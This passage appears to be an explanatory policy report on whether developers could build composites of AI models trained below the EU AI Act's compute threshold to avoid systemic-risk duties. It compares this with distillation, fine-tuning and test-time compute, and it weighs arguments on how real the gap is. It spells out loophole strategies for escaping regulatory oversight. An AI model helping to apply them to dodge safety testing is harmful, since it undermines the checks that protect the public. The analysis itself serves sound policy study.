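The harder case is an ability that remains dangerous even after stronger models appear, such as breaking into a hospital's network. Single models below the threshold may eventually acquire this ability, and a composite of them might acquire it some months earlier. Nobody appears to have measured how many months earlier. Land's system led on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles by about two months, but it used frontier models.

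### Would it cost less than compliance?

Most companies that build composites have few duties to escape, because the duties for powerful models fall on the provider, usually the company that developed the model and put it on the EU market under its own name. A company that downloads three open-weight models and combines their answers by vote is not the provider of any of them. If one of the three were above the threshold, its original developer would normally be responsible for the extra duties. The main exception is a model whose developer has clearly excluded use in the EU. A company that builds such a model into a product and sells it there anyway counts as the model's provider.

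Only a company that trains its own models has a real motive to avoid the rules this way. Suppose it has about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for training. It can train one regulated model or three smaller ones, each just below the threshold. If it scales parameters and training tokens equally with compute, the large model will have √3, or about 1.7, times as many parameters as each small one. Running all three small models for every question then takes 3/√3, or about 1.7, times as much computation as running the large one.

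That extra cost might be worthwhile if three models together were better than one large one, but models that one company trains on similar data are likely to share many mistakes. A router would avoid the extra cost but would help little unless each model had a different speciality.

Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, but a composite that runs several models costs more per answer than a single model. Suppose compliance costs €10 million a year and the composite adds one cent per answer. Using the composite to escape the rules would then save money only if it gave fewer than one billion answers a year, or about 2.7 million a day. Evasion would therefore make more sense for a specialist product with few users than for a popular chatbot.

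Staying below 10²⁵ FLOP also doesn't remove every duty. Language models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP usually count as general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, their providers must write technical documentation, have a copyright policy and give information to companies that build on the model. They must also publish a summary of the training data. Three models would need three sets of documentation. Providers who release a model free under an open-source licence can skip the documentation, but not the copyright policy or the summary.

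The European Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. According to the Commission's guidance on AI agents, how independently a model can act or how well it uses tools can be decisive. But this power applies to models, so if the danger comes from the combination, perhaps none of the components would qualify.

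This power is also a weak deterrent, because a provider that stays below the threshold must meet the extra duties only once the Commission informs it of the decision. If a provider instead crosses the threshold without notifying the Commission, the duties apply from that moment and it risks a fine.

### Has anyone done it?

No regulator or researcher appears to have documented a case of a developer using a composite to get around a compute threshold.

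This is weak evidence that nobody has tried. In April 2026, Ansari found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all relied on figures reported by developers. None had an independent technical way to check whether a company had disclosed all its training runs or had split them up to avoid a threshold.

The Commission has also had little time to find cases, and some might never become public. In late August 2026, it asked more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, about their safety measures. By October, it was reviewing their answers but had not named the companies, and the requests do not imply wrongdoing, according to the news site Arab48. The Commission's AI Office prefers to settle problems through technical discussions and expects to use its formal powers when these fail, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under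 AI Act*.

The known combined systems have explanations other than avoiding rules. The Avengers, for example, tests whether small models can compete with a large one, and nothing suggests that the small models were chosen to stay below a threshold.

Other composites, such as Fugu and Land's puzzle solver, contain a model that is probably regulated. That model's developer keeps the same duties when someone else builds the model into a product, so these composites can't be used to avoid the rules for their strongest component.

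The rules may still not cover the ability that the combination adds, such as the large gain that Poetiq's loop gave Gemini 3 Pro on ARC-AGI-2. In principle, a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one if it significantly changes the model's capabilities. The Commission's practical test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. A loop that doesn't change the model's parameters uses no training compute, so it would never meet this test, however much it improved performance. Google, as Gemini's provider, has to keep assessing the model's risks throughout the model's life, but Google can't test every system that customers build around it. Researchers have found that people can sometimes misuse a combination of models even when each model seems safe by itself.

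### Rules for systems still apply

A combined system that escapes the rules for models is still an AI system. *AI Act*, a summary by European Parliament Research, explains that the EU regulates AI systems according to the risks of their use. The law firm ECIJA reports in *European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA* (2026) that the Commission has confirmed that AI agents can count as systems and that they typically contain at least one general-purpose model. Software that ranks job applicants, for example, will have to meet the rules for high-risk systems from 2 December 2027, regardless of how many models it uses.

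The Commission's draft guidelines extend this to linked systems. If several agents coordinate their actions for a high-risk purpose, they can fall under the high-risk rules together, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. Describing the product vaguely may not exempt a developer either. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and doesn't exclude high-risk uses, the draft treats those uses as intended, according to Mayer Brown.

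Other EU laws may apply at the same time. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists the data protection regulation, the Cyber Resilience Act and the revised product liability rules, among others.

The high-risk rules do not fully replace the duties for powerful models, because they depend on a system's intended use, such as hiring or border control. A composite sold only for writing software might not be high-risk, even if it were as good at finding security flaws as a frontier model. Its developer would not have to run the systemic-risk tests required of the frontier model's provider.

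### Easier ways around a threshold

Legal scholars have paid more attention to methods of getting more ability out of one model. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) estimates how much training compute several of these methods save. Pistillo and Villalobos wrote before the Commission published its guidelines, which have since settled some of their questions. The table compares the methods with composites.

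| Method | Estimated effect | Does it count towards the EU threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | About 2% better performance once it uses 14.4% of the original compute | Yes, if the original provider does it |
| Distillation (training a model on another's outputs) | Up to about 10 times less training compute | The teacher's training does not count |
| Expanding a smaller trained model into a larger one | 20% to 76% less training compute | Yes, including the smaller model's training |
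| Heavy use of computation when answering | About 100 times less training compute, for 100 to 1,000 times more computation per answer | No |
| Running separate models together | No estimate | No rule adds them |

Pistillo and Villalobos warn that the estimates come from experiments that other researchers designed for different purposes, so they are rough.

Distillation is the most attractive of these methods because it produces a single model that is cheap to run. Pistillo and Villalobos recommended that regulators take a tenfold saving into account. The Commission instead told providers that they may leave out the teacher's training compute. They must still count the compute used to generate private training data, but this is small. If three teachers the size of DeepSeek-V3 each generated a trillion tokens, that would add only 2.2 × 10²³ FLOP to the student's total, while the 9.9 × 10²⁴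 FLOP used to train the teachers would not count.

A developer trying to evade the rules might therefore find a composite more useful for training a single model than for selling directly. It could train the model on the composite's answers and then sell only that model. How much of the composite's ability the new model kept would depend on the task.

Lawmakers can write rules for distillation. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million. A similar rule in Europe would cover a model distilled from a regulated model, but not one distilled from several smaller models.

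A company may not escape the EU AI Act by keeping a powerful teacher model in-house. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act can cover models a company never releases. The Commission's guidelines give the example of a model used for internal processes that are essential to a product.

Fine-tuning offers less room to escape the rules, but the guidelines seem to leave a gap when a second company does it. Suppose a company downloads a model trained with 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP and adds 10²⁴ of its own. The total of 1.07 × 10²⁵ is over the threshold. But the company normally counts as the provider of a new model only if it adds more than a third of the original compute, which here is about 3.2 × 10²⁴. The original developer isn't responsible for training that someone else added, so the extra duties might apply to no one. The one-third test is only an indication,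 though, and the Commission could decide otherwise.

Of these methods, heavy computation at answer time is the most similar to a composite, and many composites depend on it. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP could match one trained with 10²⁶ by using 100 to 1,000 times the usual computation per answer. An answer that normally costs one cent would then cost between $1 and $10. For mathematics and programming, they estimate that using 100,000 to a million times more computation per answer could reduce the training compute needed by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. Extra attempts often stop helping long before that, as happened with GPT-5.4 nano on software repairs.

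### Is this a real gap or a hypothetical one?

One argument that the gap is real is that the rules treat merged and separate models differently. The Commission adds two models' compute together when a developer averages their parameters, but not when the developer has them exchange text. A user who gets equally capable answers faces the same risk either way. A developer can also make a combined system stronger without further training, after its components have passed every test.

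Pistillo and Villalobos support part of this argument. They argue that methods that reduce training compute can let developers avoid safety tests and reports. They also suggest studying two methods that composites rely on: scaffolding (software around a model) and choosing among several solutions. They cite the legal scholar Sandra Wachter, who warns that a threshold gives companies a reason to stay just below it without making their models less dangerous. In a policy brief for Mila, the Quebec AI institute, Nugteren writes that when models from several companies interact, it becomes less clear how risks arise and who has to manage them.

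Heim and Koessler make the best general case for calling evasion hypothetical. They argue that, for a given design and training method, a model trained with less compute is less capable and therefore less risky. A developer who stays below the threshold therefore ends up with a less capable model. They also see the threshold as only a first filter, which regulators use to choose which models to examine more closely. Such a filter can miss some dangerous systems and still be useful, as long as regulators have other tools.

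Heim and Koessler's argument is about single models, and a composite could weaken it by restoring some of the lost ability. They cite estimates that improvements after the main training run can have the same effect as multiplying training compute by 5 to 20. At the top of that range, a model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP could perform like one trained with 6 × 10²⁵. But such improvements make training compute a rough measure of ability even without composites.

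The two sides disagree mainly about how much ability a combination can restore. If composites of models below the threshold could regularly match the frontier, the gap in the rules would be serious, because anyone could build such a composite from downloaded models. The evidence so far favours Heim and Koessler. The rules as written do leave a gap, but a developer who wanted to exploit it would usually do better with distillation or a newer, more efficient model.

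That could change if regulators raise the threshold. Ansari cites a proposal to raise the EU's threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP. Kimi K3 would then almost certainly fall below it, so a developer could use the best open-weight models as components without giving up any ability.

Adding up the components' training compute would be a poor way to close the gap. Four models the size of DeepSeek-V3 behind a router would together exceed the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, even though only one of them answers each question and the system may be no better than its best model. A system that runs one of these models a thousand times would stay below the threshold, because the model's training counts only once.

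California's lawmakers considered two other approaches in Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, the final bill also covered copies of a regulated model that someone had combined with other software. It would have applied to a composite that included a frontier model, but not to one made only of smaller models. An earlier draft covered any model that could be expected to perform as well on common benchmarks as a 2024 model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A similar test for whole systems could cover a composite of any design, but regulators would have to decide which benchmarks to trust and how much computation to allow for each answer.
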